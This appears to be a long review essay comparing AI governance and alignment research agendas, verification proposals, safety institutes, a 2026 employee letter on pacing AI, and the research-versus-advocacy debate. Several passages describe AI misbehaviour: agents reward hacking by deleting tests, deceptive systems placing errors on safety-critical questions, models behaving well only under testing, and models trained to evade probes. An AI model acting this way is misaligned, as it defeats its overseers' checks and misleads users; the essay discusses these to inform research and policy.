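| Reuel and colleagues (2025) | No forecast | Technical researchers and funders | Can anyone build a tool that does this? | No | A tool or measurement that works |
| Barnett and Scher (2025) | Superintelligence within years or decades | US national security officials and governance researchers | What would this scenario require? | About 40% marked as especially important | A plan or power that governments could use, above all for a halt |
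| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Large AI projects need thousands of chips for months | Engineers | Can a verifier detect this kind of cheating? | Selected, not ranked | A method that survives attack |
| Longview's hardware call (2025) | Mechanisms should be usable in one to five years | Grant applicants | Can you build this device? | Yes | A prototype that meets a specification |
| Pratt and Khan (2025) | Agents are coming, but there is time to prepare | Policymakers | Which laws apply, and which interventions work? | No | Evidence for choosing a policy |
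| Ziosi and colleagues (2026) | No forecast, but frontier AI doesn't fit older standards | Developers, regulators and other named groups | How should this step of risk management work? | No, but sorted by type | Scientific agreement, a revised standard or better practice |

Writers tend to rank questions when they are already committed to a budget or a view of the future. Longview had a limited budget. Barnett and Scher have a definite view of where AI is heading, so they can say which questions matter most if they are right. Reuel and colleagues stay neutral about policies, which leaves them little basis for preferring one tool to another.

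### From political questions to engineering tasks

The questions have also become more technical, though not in every document. Dafoe asked what starts a race between countries and how they might escape it. Reuel and colleagues cite his worry about a race that sacrifices safety and say it could imply a need for technical security mechanisms. Engineers can build such mechanisms, but doing so would leave open why the countries are racing and whether either wants to stop.

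The agendas' approach to surveillance changed in the same way. Dafoe asked political questions about it: whether AI would make surveillance cheap enough to strengthen authoritarian governments, and whether cryptography could let a state watch for threats without reading everyone's messages. The 2025 survey mentions surveillance as a side effect for others to manage, warning that tools for monitoring AI chips could also be used to spy on people who use the chips legitimately.

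Engineering tasks have advantages, since their answers are easier to test and rivals can agree on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of rival American and Chinese companies. It left AI policy research out of scope, which presumably made agreement much easier.

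But their report also shows why leaving it out is a problem. The report acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It describes the science on sexual abuse imagery as comparatively mature and says the main obstacles include standardisation and adoption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data filter prevents 95% of a certain harm at companies that use it, and that these companies are responsible for 40% of the harm. The filter then prevents 38% of the total. Improving it to 99% raises this to 39.6%, while persuading companies responsible for another 40% to adopt the old filter raises it to 76%. Researchers who work from a list of technical problems will try to improve the filter. Getting more companies to adopt it requires understanding why they haven't, which is the kind of question Dafoe's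 politics cluster was meant to cover.

Some recent documents still include these questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who will hold power, and Longview funded work on the same subject through its 2026 call. Pratt and Khan ask where markets will fail to correct a problem. The field has probably added engineering questions faster than it has dropped political ones, but someone who read only the technical lists would get a narrow idea of the field.

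### What alignment researchers ask instead

Technical alignment had an influential problem list two years before Dafoe's agenda. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five problems that researchers could study with the systems of the time. One was reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The others were avoiding harmful side effects, supervising tasks that are expensive to check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from training.

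A good comparison is *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. It distinguishes two ways alignment can fail.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to delete the tests. This is misspecification, because the reward didn't capture what the developer wanted. Now suppose the developer rewards programs that users approve of, and in training the users approve only of correct ones. Writing correct code and pleasing the user then earn the same reward, so the training data can't determine which goal the agent learns, a problem called underspecification. Nobody will notice the difference until a user approves of a program with a hidden fault.

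In both cases, researchers study the agent and how it learned. A governance researcher would study the people around it, and might ask whether the developer must tell customers about the fault or how a customer could check that the developer has fixed it.

The agendas also differ in how they judge success. Schmidt Sciences requires a method to change what a system learns, not just how it behaves on familiar examples, and to keep working in new conditions. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set a more mathematical goal in its 2025 agenda. It wants "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will give a system a certain property, such as honesty, if the process has enough good data, training time and network capacity.

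Such a proof would usually still allow a small error rate, ε. If ε is 0.0001, a system that answers a million questions may get 100 wrong. Suppose 50 of the questions are critical to safety. If the errors are random, the expected number of wrong critical answers is

50 × 0.0001 = 0.005

But a deceptive system that can choose where to make its 100 errors could get all 50 wrong. The team acknowledges this problem and says it is far from being able to build a full safety case this way.

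One open problem in technical alignment concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. In some debates, a dishonest system can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. For an argument of size 50, the dishonest system might need 50², or 2,500, steps and the honest one 2^50, or about 10^15. A mathematician who designs a debate without this flaw can prove that the flaw is absent, and others can check the proof. A governance question such as whether China would accept an American inspector can't be settled by proof.

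### Values, rivals and questions that expire

Alignment researchers can postpone some disputes about values. Two people who disagree about what a chatbot should say on abortion can still work together on making it follow whatever instructions it gets. But researchers can't postpone every dispute. Schmidt Sciences, for example, asks how a model should act when its instructions are morally ambiguous. Governance researchers face these disputes earlier, since writing a rule requires some account of whose interests it serves. Dafoe connects the two fields by suggesting that countries or companies might have to negotiate explicitly over a system's goals, depending on how hard safety turns out to be.

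Competitors' behaviour matters more for governance than for technical alignment. A pause on AI development may fail if one competitor ignores it, but a proof about debate as an alignment method holds whatever competitors do. Alignment researchers instead have to guard against the model itself, which may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

Regulators have already dealt with companies that cheat on tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Dafoe cites the scandal in his discussion of AI safety as an example of a company pursuing profit at society's expense. Schmidt Sciences compares misalignment to principal-agent problems in economics, where someone hires an agent who knows more than they do and wants something different. Governance and alignment researchers can therefore learn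 from each other how to test an agent that has a reason to cheat.

How long a question stays relevant seems to depend more on its form than on its field. Three of the five problems from 2016 reappear in Schmidt Sciences' agenda ten years later: reward hacking, supervision of work that people can't easily check, and conditions that differ from training. Dafoe's question about whether outsiders can tell if a system is safe has also lasted. By contrast, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) warns that models quickly reach top scores on many benchmarks, even difficult ones. The Singapore document added a section on society's resilience a year after its first edition, because misuse and malfunctions were increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

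Governance questions can also become obsolete for political reasons. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, any research on how to enforce its reporting threshold for data centres lost its main use. Elections rarely make technical alignment problems obsolete, although they may determine who funds the work.

### Where the writers draw the line

Dafoe distinguishes building AI from the institutions around it. In a footnote, he says that AI safety and AI governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work that beneficial AI requires. Hardware that reports on a chip's use is hard to classify this way, because it is engineering but has little purpose unless some institution reads the reports.

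Reuel and colleagues select research by its aim, so their survey covers direct safety research only where it supports governance. Casper and Mindermann select by discipline, covering technical research but not policy research. Their list of safety priorities therefore includes hardware-enabled mechanisms and secure infrastructure for outside evaluators, both of which Reuel and colleagues would call technical governance.

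These definitions match on how to classify a treaty lawyer or a mathematician working on debate, but differ on how to classify many of the tools that researchers in both fields want.

**Interpretability for audits.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic gives the example of detecting when a model is writing insecure code. If h is the list of numbers inside the model at that moment, the probe calculates

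score = w · h + b

where w and b come from labelled examples, and a high score means that the code is probably insecure. A developer can use the score during training to discourage insecure code, which is alignment work. An auditor can use the same score to check the developer's claim that the finished model writes secure code, which is governance.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less useful for auditing. Suppose 11% of a model's programs are insecure and the probe catches 90% of those, so it flags about 10% of all programs (ignoring false alarms). The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged, and the flagged share falls to 1%. The model may now write insecure programs only 1.1% of the time, or it may write as many as before but in a form that the probe catches only 9% of the time. Both would produce the same 1%, so an auditor needs another probe or test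 that the developer hasn't trained against.

Reuel and colleagues count work on open-weight models that resist malicious modification as governance, because such models would give policymakers another way to prevent misuse. Casper and Mindermann put this work under the development of trustworthy systems. Anthropic wants models that have "unlearned" dangerous knowledge to behave almost as if they had never had it, even after further training meant to restore it, and considers this problem largely unsolved.

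This work fits poorly under alignment in the strict sense. If a criminal downloads a model and retrains it to help with attacks, the model may do exactly what the criminal intends, and this work aims to prevent that.

The purpose also changes what counts as success. Suppose a new method raises the cost of restoring the dangerous knowledge from $200 to $200,000. A researcher who wanted the knowledge gone has failed, but the method is still useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the release, since the higher cost would deter most lone criminals, though not a state.

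Dangerous-capability tests, such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, don't make the model safer, so the survey's exclusion clearly doesn't cover them. But Dafoe's distinction places them under safety, because they study the AI system rather than an institution. Anthropic includes capability tests among its safety recommendations and says some of them belong in secure laboratories working with governments.

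A test with the same questions may be good enough for a developer but useless to a regulator. A developer checking whether its safeguards need more work can run a rough test every week and correct a mistake the following week. A regulator who uses the result to block a release needs a procedure that was fixed in advance and that the developer can challenge.

### Who should do the work, and who should pay

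Since the same method can serve either alignment or governance, employers have little reason to divide technical staff between the two. Many researchers already work on both. At least six of the 2025 survey's 33 authors, including Bucknall and Casper, also worked on the Singapore document. Reuel and colleagues direct specialists in machine-learning theory to problems under five of their six capacities. MIRI has worked in both fields, and UK AISI, a government body, runs an alignment team.

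Companies divide the work in other ways. Anthropic has separate teams for testing the limits of its models' capabilities, interpretability, societal impacts and alignment. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one team at Google DeepMind handles capability tests, threat models and the company's safety framework, and another tests alignment. DeepMind's arrangement probably makes it easier for testers to learn which results would trigger a decision. It could also pressure them to produce convenient results, which is a reason to have outside testers as well.

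Alignment research and governance tools need different support. UK AISI's alignment team tries to divide its problems into pieces that a complexity theorist or game theorist can solve without understanding the whole plan. It thinks the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists. Governance tools are harder to delegate this way, because an engineer building an audit tool has to keep checking what the auditor may see and what the law requires. Funders should therefore budget for the auditor's time as well as the engineer's.

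Funders' categories can leave some research without an obvious source of funding. The Alignment Project is a fund of more than £15 million backed by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists. According to UK AISI, its grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can also offer access to computing. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to risks from misaligned AI, including ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries. A probe that a company uses to monitor its own agents fits this scope well, but a version for checking what the company tells a regulator is a less obvious fit. Coefficient Giving's general call for governance proposals has closed.

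An applicant can reduce this problem by naming who would use the result and what decision it would change. A funder can then judge the project by that use rather than its label. For a probe, it would make sense to pay one team to develop the method with a company and another to build auditors a separate version that the company never sees.

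## What policy research organizations and safety institutes took up, 2019 to 2026

Researchers can name a user for their work in advance, but it is harder to show afterwards that anyone used it. Three kinds of evidence could suggest that an organisation took up an agenda:

- People who worked on the agenda moved to the organisation.
- The organisation's documents cite the agenda.
- Its programmes, or the rules it helped to write, adopt the agenda's questions.

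A staff move, a citation or a shared research question does not by itself prove that an agenda had influence. Someone who leaves a research group for a government job may stop working on the group's questions, or may have held the same views before joining the group. A writer can cite an agenda out of courtesy. Two organisations may start work on the same question because of the same event, such as a new law or a break-in.

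Suppose an observer gives even odds that an agenda shaped an institute's new programme, and then learns that the programme covers verification. If the agenda did shape it, that had a 90% chance of happening. If it didn't, the chance was still 60%, because rivalry with China makes the subject attractive anyway. The observer should now put the probability of influence at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

which is only slightly higher than before. Now suppose the programme also repeats an unusual phrase from the agenda, which had a 30% chance with influence and a 1% chance without it. If the two signs are independent, the probability rises to about 98%. The numbers are invented, but they show why distinctive wording is much better evidence than a shared subject.

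### GovAI in 2018 and 2025

Uptake is easiest to trace at GovAI, which published Dafoe's agenda. According to its *Annual Report 2018*, GovAI had five full-time researchers and produced more than ten pieces of research that year. Several fit the agenda well. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI strategy, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, and Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked what policies for superintelligent AI should achieve. But Dafoe also directed the group, so his agenda may have described work that was already under way.

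Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, dates its founding to about 2016. By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff and had moved from Oxford to London. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost double the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its main research areas were risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation of frontier AI, and AI agents.

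Most of this work is closer to regulators' daily problems than to Dafoe's questions about great powers. For example, GovAI's researchers forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028 and studied how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The six areas don't include verification or ideal governance, which Dafoe called the least developed cluster. But GovAI planned to expand in 2026 into how states use AI, including for military purposes, which would bring back part of the 2018 programme.

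One of the 2025 studies shows how specific the questions have become. Luca Righetti asked what a company's test of biological skills implies about actual risk. He assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it would also help them plan an attack. In his model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The implied average toll of one such epidemic is

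12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar medians, though all of them were very uncertain.

Ziosi and colleagues ask how developers could tie their limits on risk to actual harm. Righetti's method is a partial answer, but he published it in December 2025, two months before their list came out. GovAI's study of companies that judge their risk relative to competitors also appeared in 2025. Its proposal for infrastructure that identifies AI agents came out that year too, eight months before Partnership on AI asked policymakers to consider such infrastructure. An open-problem list can record what researchers are already doing, so a match between a list and a programme doesn't show which came first.

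The careers of two early GovAI employees are stronger evidence. In 2018 GovAI was a very small team that had just hired Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung as project managers. By November 2025 Leung was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both reached posts where they could shape what governments ask of AI companies. This fits Dafoe's claim that most of the value of governance research comes from trained people, but it doesn't show that either of them pursued Dafoe's research questions in those posts.

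GovAI now trains people on a larger scale. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications, nearly double the previous year's total, and hosted about 80 fellows for three months each. (Its annual report gives both 74 and 81.) About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed, because people chosen for 80 places from 18,000 applications are likely to do well anyway. If 45% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also found such jobs, the fellowship would account for about 12 careers out of 80. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, which would be much more informative if it also tracked the applicants who narrowly missed a place.

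### Five other research organisations

| Organisation | Began | Relevant research | Documented link to an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | AI and national security, including automated AI research | Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot joined from GovAI's 2018 network |
| RAND | 1948, long before its work on AI | Verification of AI agreements | Mauricio Baker co-wrote the 2025 survey and led RAND's verification list |
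| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | AI agents and AI chips | Onni Aarne co-wrote the 2025 survey |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | By 2024 | Verification and risk management | Robert Trager co-wrote the 2025 survey, and the initiative published two lists of its own |
| MIRI's technical governance team | February 2024 | Verification, evaluations and a possible halt | Two members wrote its 2025 agenda |

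GovAI's Anderljung, Garfinkel and Alan Chan also co-wrote the 2025 survey. The survey therefore shares authors with GovAI and with three of the five organisations in the table, so it is unsurprising that their programmes resemble it. These people probably knew the survey's questions, but it is hard to say that the survey changed their minds, because they helped write it.

CSET has the weakest link to an agenda. It grew into a large source of research on chips, talent and China. Dafoe had mentioned all three, but an institute for technology and national security would probably have studied them anyway. Its influence on later work is easier to document. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used CSET's research on AI systems that build AI when it recommended, in a 2026 report, what companies should disclose.

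According to MIRI, Lisa Thiergart founded its technical governance team in February 2024, and Aaron Scher, who works mainly on verification, joined in July. They published their list of verification methods that year. The team's research agenda, by Scher and Peter Barnett, followed in 2025, so it can't have started the verification work, though it may have influenced later work.

Shared teachers and employers could also explain why people in this field ask similar questions, even if no one follows a published agenda. All four people described on MIRI's staff page spent time in MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, and Thiergart mentored one of them there.

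### The British and American institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the same month and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

The best-documented case of a list of questions influencing these institutes' work involves a funder. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call funded LAB-Bench and Cybench, which both institutes used to test new models. The institutes would have needed tests of biology and hacking skills even without the call, but those tests might have been worse.

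The institutes have concentrated on assessment, one of the six capacities in the 2025 survey. The British institute also built Inspect, the shared testing software, and runs a team and a fund for alignment, a topic the survey leaves out. Its demonstration with OpenMined and Anthropic touched on two other capacities, access and verification. CAISI has done some work on a fourth, operationalization: it issued draft guidelines on misuse in 2025 and later requested information on monitoring agents.

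Several subjects are missing or marginal in the research that the two institutes have made public:

- how to count and locate the chips that a state owns
- who should appoint a company's auditors, and who should pay them
- when a government would take over AI development, and whether rival states would accept inspectors
- what people would want from a world with very capable AI

Some of these gaps are sensible. A government laboratory can test a model without taking a position on nationalising the company that made it, and its staff can hardly publish a paper on when their own ministers might nationalise it. The gap in verification is harder to justify, because the work needs expensive hardware and cooperation from companies, and a government institute is better placed than a university to get both.

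In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that CAISI is too small for the work ahead. They want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, about seven times what GovAI spent in 2025. That would pay for 184 staff, some of whom would be stationed inside AI companies. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Neither the government nor the companies have agreed on guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress, and the report recommends that CAISI write them.

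### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

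Accounts of the number of signatures differ because it grew quickly. There were 1,134 on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and over 1,300 by the time Fist and colleagues wrote. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

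According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but weaker evidence of what a typical employee thinks, who may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it.

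The word "verification" doesn't appear in the letter, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown. According to a copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, at least three of the 70 people who added a public comment used the word "verifiable". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted verifiable coordination between countries, Dawn Song of Meta wanted verifiable evaluations, and Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wanted verifiable oversight that also covers models a company keeps private. Treaty inspectors, test designers and domestic regulators would need different tools to verify these.

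Some names on the list also appear on research agendas. Laura Weidinger, who led the 2025 call for an evaluation science, signed as a Google scientist. Tobin South, one of the survey's 33 authors, signed as an Anthropic employee. The list also includes a Luca Righetti at OpenAI, who shares a name with GovAI's former head of threat modelling. So a few of the signers had thought about the questions, but three people among more than a thousand can't explain the letter.

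The letter's vague wording helped people with different views sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace wasn't dangerous yet. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said the idea of pacing needed much more clarity. Nate Soares of MIRI, an outside critic, objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" and "security measures" make the danger sound manageable by ordinary means. His complaint is fair if superintelligence is as dangerous as he believes, but a letter that said so would probably have lost many signatories.

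### 23 recommendations nine days later

Fist and colleagues published their report on 6 August. The letter prompted the report, but they criticise its writers for not justifying their claims and for making a request that could mean almost any policy. They find some evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. They are less sure whether automation would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, but they think the risk justifies cheap preparations.

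They also define "pacing". The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, to society's defences or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today under this plan, whereas Barnett and Scher want to prepare for a halt. Both plans need some way to tell what a company or country is doing with its computers.

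Eight of the 23 recommendations concern verification. Numbers 7 to 12 are mostly about building the technology, starting with an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI would lead together with industry. Under number 22, the US government would use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Under number 23, countries with national AI institutes would develop the technical capacity together.

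According to the Institute for Progress, no organisation currently has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. The proposed consortium would decide what to verify and by when, pay research teams, lend them hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The cost of hardware is a serious obstacle for small teams. A single rack of the latest chips can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, more than Longview's whole hardware call was worth.

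The most original proposal is a contest in which the competitors try to cheat one another:

1. Teams submit verification systems, and judges choose the best.
2. Each chosen team gets a small computer cluster that draws less than a megawatt, which is enough for up to about 1,000 H100 chips.
3. The teams make mock agreements, for example to run existing models but not train new ones.
4. Organisers pay prizes to a team that breaks an agreement without being caught, or that proves another team broke one.

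This would produce results from systems under deliberate attack, the evidence most obviously missing from the verification lists. The report concedes that no contest can match an attack by a major state's intelligence service, so a system that survived would still need much harder tests.

The report is also more specific than most problem lists about who should act. Ziosi and colleagues assign questions to "regulators", whereas Fist and colleagues name CAISI, Congress, the research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. But they leave the deadlines for verification to a consortium that doesn't exist yet, so the verification part of the report isn't a roadmap with dates.

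Some of the recommendations may also work against each other. Recommendations 15 to 21 would extend the American lead over China, partly through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead gives the United States time and leverage. A Chinese official could reasonably see the same measures as an attempt to win the race, which would make the cooperation proposed in number 22 harder to achieve.

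### Following verification from 2018 to 2026

Some of the links between Dafoe's agenda, the 2025 survey, the letter, the report and the US-China dialogue are better supported than others, although together they look like the development of one idea.

| Possible connection | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's agenda to the survey | The survey's authors cite Dafoe on races that sacrifice safety | Citation documented, influence on the verification questions only plausible |
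| Survey to the treaty verification lists | Baker and Trager worked on the survey and then on lists | Shared people documented, influence plausible |
| Verification lists to the letter | The signatories ask for technical tools but name no source | Plausible |
| Anthropic's research of June 2026 to the letter | Both concern tools to "deliberately pace" AI, and Anthropic connects them itself | Well documented |
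| Survey to the Institute for Progress report | Tim Fist co-wrote both | Shared author documented, influence plausible |
| Letter to the Institute for Progress report | Fist and colleagues name the letter as their occasion | Documented |
| Institute for Progress report to the US-China dialogue | The dialogue was already planned | No evidence of influence |

The best evidence about the letter's origin points to Anthropic. In June it had published research arguing that the world lacked tools to pace AI development deliberately, and it referred to that research when it endorsed the letter. The letter and the research also share a phrase too distinctive to be easily explained by their common subject. Anthropic's researchers may have read the verification lists, but nothing in the letter shows it. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, probably explains much of the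 letter's timing and many of its signatures.

Fist is the clearest human link. He helped write a survey that lists verification as one of six capacities, and two years later, as first author of a report, he recommended that the US government fund it. Baker, who led RAND's list, is one of two people thanked for comments on that report. Fist and colleagues published eight recommendations on verification nine days after the letter, so they probably had most of the material ready and used the letter to get attention for it. If so, the earlier research mattered because it gave them specific proposals to make when officials might be listening.

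Under this explanation, Dafoe's agenda had less influence. It had little detail on verification, GovAI didn't make verification a main area of research, and people who had never read Dafoe could have come to the subject from nuclear arms control, as many of the later writers did.

The last connection is the weakest. On 6 August, Fist and colleagues were already referring to the bilateral dialogue, so their report can't have caused it. Sharing test methods, one of the topics VOA reported in November, could help both sides evaluate models, but it wouldn't show either side how the other was using its data centres. A published agenda that included verification, or an official's statement about where the idea came from, would be much better evidence that recommendation 22 had any effect.

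Attention to technical verification has also grown faster than the supply of people and working equipment. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, and calls even that figure optimistic. It also says that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. Eight years after Dafoe's agenda, a US negotiator who wanted to offer China a verified limit on AI training would still have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies and intrusive inspections.

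## The criticism that the agendas miss what policymakers need

Some critics doubt that most of AI governance needs more research. They say researchers already produce more ideas than anyone takes to officials, that the ideas are too abstract to become law, and that calls for better evidence give governments an excuse to wait. Some problems do require more research, such as a treaty negotiator's lack of working inspection equipment.

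An account of how research becomes policy helps in judging these criticisms. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly separate "streams". The first is problems that people think the government should deal with. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists work on for years whether or not anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, public opinion and who holds office. An event such as a disaster or a change of government can bring the streams together and open a policy window, a short period in which a previously impossible policy change becomes possible. Somebody still has to connect a ready proposal to the problem that officials are suddenly worried about. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

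Opportunities to influence AI policy can pass quickly. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where Vice President Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Attention returned in 2026, when the Institute for Progress published its report nine days after the employees' letter.

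If Kingdon is right, a research agenda can supply only part of one stream. That becomes a problem if the field neglects everything else.

### Too many researchers, too few advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued in 2025 that the AI governance field neglects advocacy. He reasoned that AI companies will take reckless risks until somebody changes their incentives, which mostly means passing laws, and that research influences laws only if people take it to officials. He thought too few people do this. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers working on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

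Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted policy analysts and fellows as researchers and communications directors as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone working on technical alignment. He didn't publish the list, because some organisations would rather not be known for working on AI safety, so outsiders can't easily check his judgements.

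He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 people at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0.

Researchers also talk to officials, so Green-Lowe assumes that they spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. With about 200 researchers, that removes the equivalent of 20 people from research but adds 10 to advocacy, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1. He considers these assumptions generous, but they are guesses. If researchers spent 30% of their time on advocacy and were as effective as professionals, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1.

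He also had a stake in the answer, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP, and a donor who accepted his argument would have had a reason to fund groups like it. He was open about this, and his count may well be roughly right, but a second count by someone without that stake would be very useful.

### What one more advocate is worth

A donor needs to know what one more person would add in each job, but even a perfect count would show only how many people already do it. Green-Lowe connects the two by arguing that support staff are worth less when they have few people to support, just as a surveyor is very useful to a building crew of 1,000 but almost useless to a crew of two.

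This can be made more precise. Suppose the chance of a good law is proportional to the amount of advocacy multiplied by the quality of the proposals. One more advocate increases advocacy by

1 / 55.75 ≈ 1.8%

while one more researcher increases the research staff by

1 / 202.5 ≈ 0.5%

The researcher is worth as much as the advocate only if that extra 0.5% of staff improves the proposals by 1.8%. Another general survey of AI risks is unlikely to do that, but working out what an auditor should measure quite possibly would, since an advocate can't do much with an audit bill when nobody knows how to audit. The total of 202.5 doesn't show such differences. Technical verification, for example, has so few specialists that it could be short of researchers even if the field as a whole has too many.

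The calculation also assumes that the two jobs serve the same people. A published method for counting compute can help regulators in Brussels as well as lobbyists in Washington, and can still help them five years later, while a good meeting with a senator is harder to reuse. A researcher who moves into advocacy also may not be very good at it, as Green-Lowe partly admits when he says the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers.

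The ratio is therefore a reason to scrutinise the next research grant, especially since funders already favour topics that fit a grant. But it can't show that another advocate would do more good than another researcher.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

The figure of 3.6 appeared again in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. A footnote credits the count to Green-Lowe, so this is the same evidence used twice. The essay argues more broadly that good safety practices already exist, that companies and governments don't apply them because few influential people understand the danger, and that more advocacy would change that.

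Ratings from the non-profit SaferAI give some support to the first claim. The best company scored only 35%, but a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 59%, so companies could improve a great deal without any new ideas. But the other 41 points depend on things that no company was doing. Some of those may need only money or a law, while others may need research.

The essay also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He later raised the 7% figure to 19%. These are one forecaster's guesses about what an agreement would achieve, and they don't cover whether advocates could bring one about.

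For the claim about awareness, CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. A reader then used an AI model to look for the underlying idea instead, and the head of CeSIA replied with a narrower count:

| What they looked for | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The word "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| The word "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| The word "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
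| Any concern about loss of control or similar | 108 | 7% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | About 9 | 0.6% |

The single result for "takeover" is a poor measure of how many submissions raised loss of control, because a writer can describe the same danger as "disempowerment". The reader's estimate of 7%, which the head of CeSIA added to his essay, is better. He is still right that very few submissions mention extinction. But some organisations avoid the subject in public even though their staff worry about it. He describes a joint statement by about ten groups that named no specific risk because the groups feared officials would stop reading. A submission about incident reporting could also help prevent loss of control without mentioning it.

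His own meetings are more direct evidence. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums didn't know that serious people consider AI a catastrophic risk. Green-Lowe similarly reports that at least five congressional offices were surprised in December 2024 to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Both accounts are advocates' recollections of officials who agreed to meet them. A survey of officials would be much better evidence, and would also show how many had heard the argument and rejected it.

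Awareness in the US Congress is also rising. According to a tracker that the essay cites, 40 members had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so about 15 months later. Advocacy may explain much of the increase, but so may the AI systems themselves.

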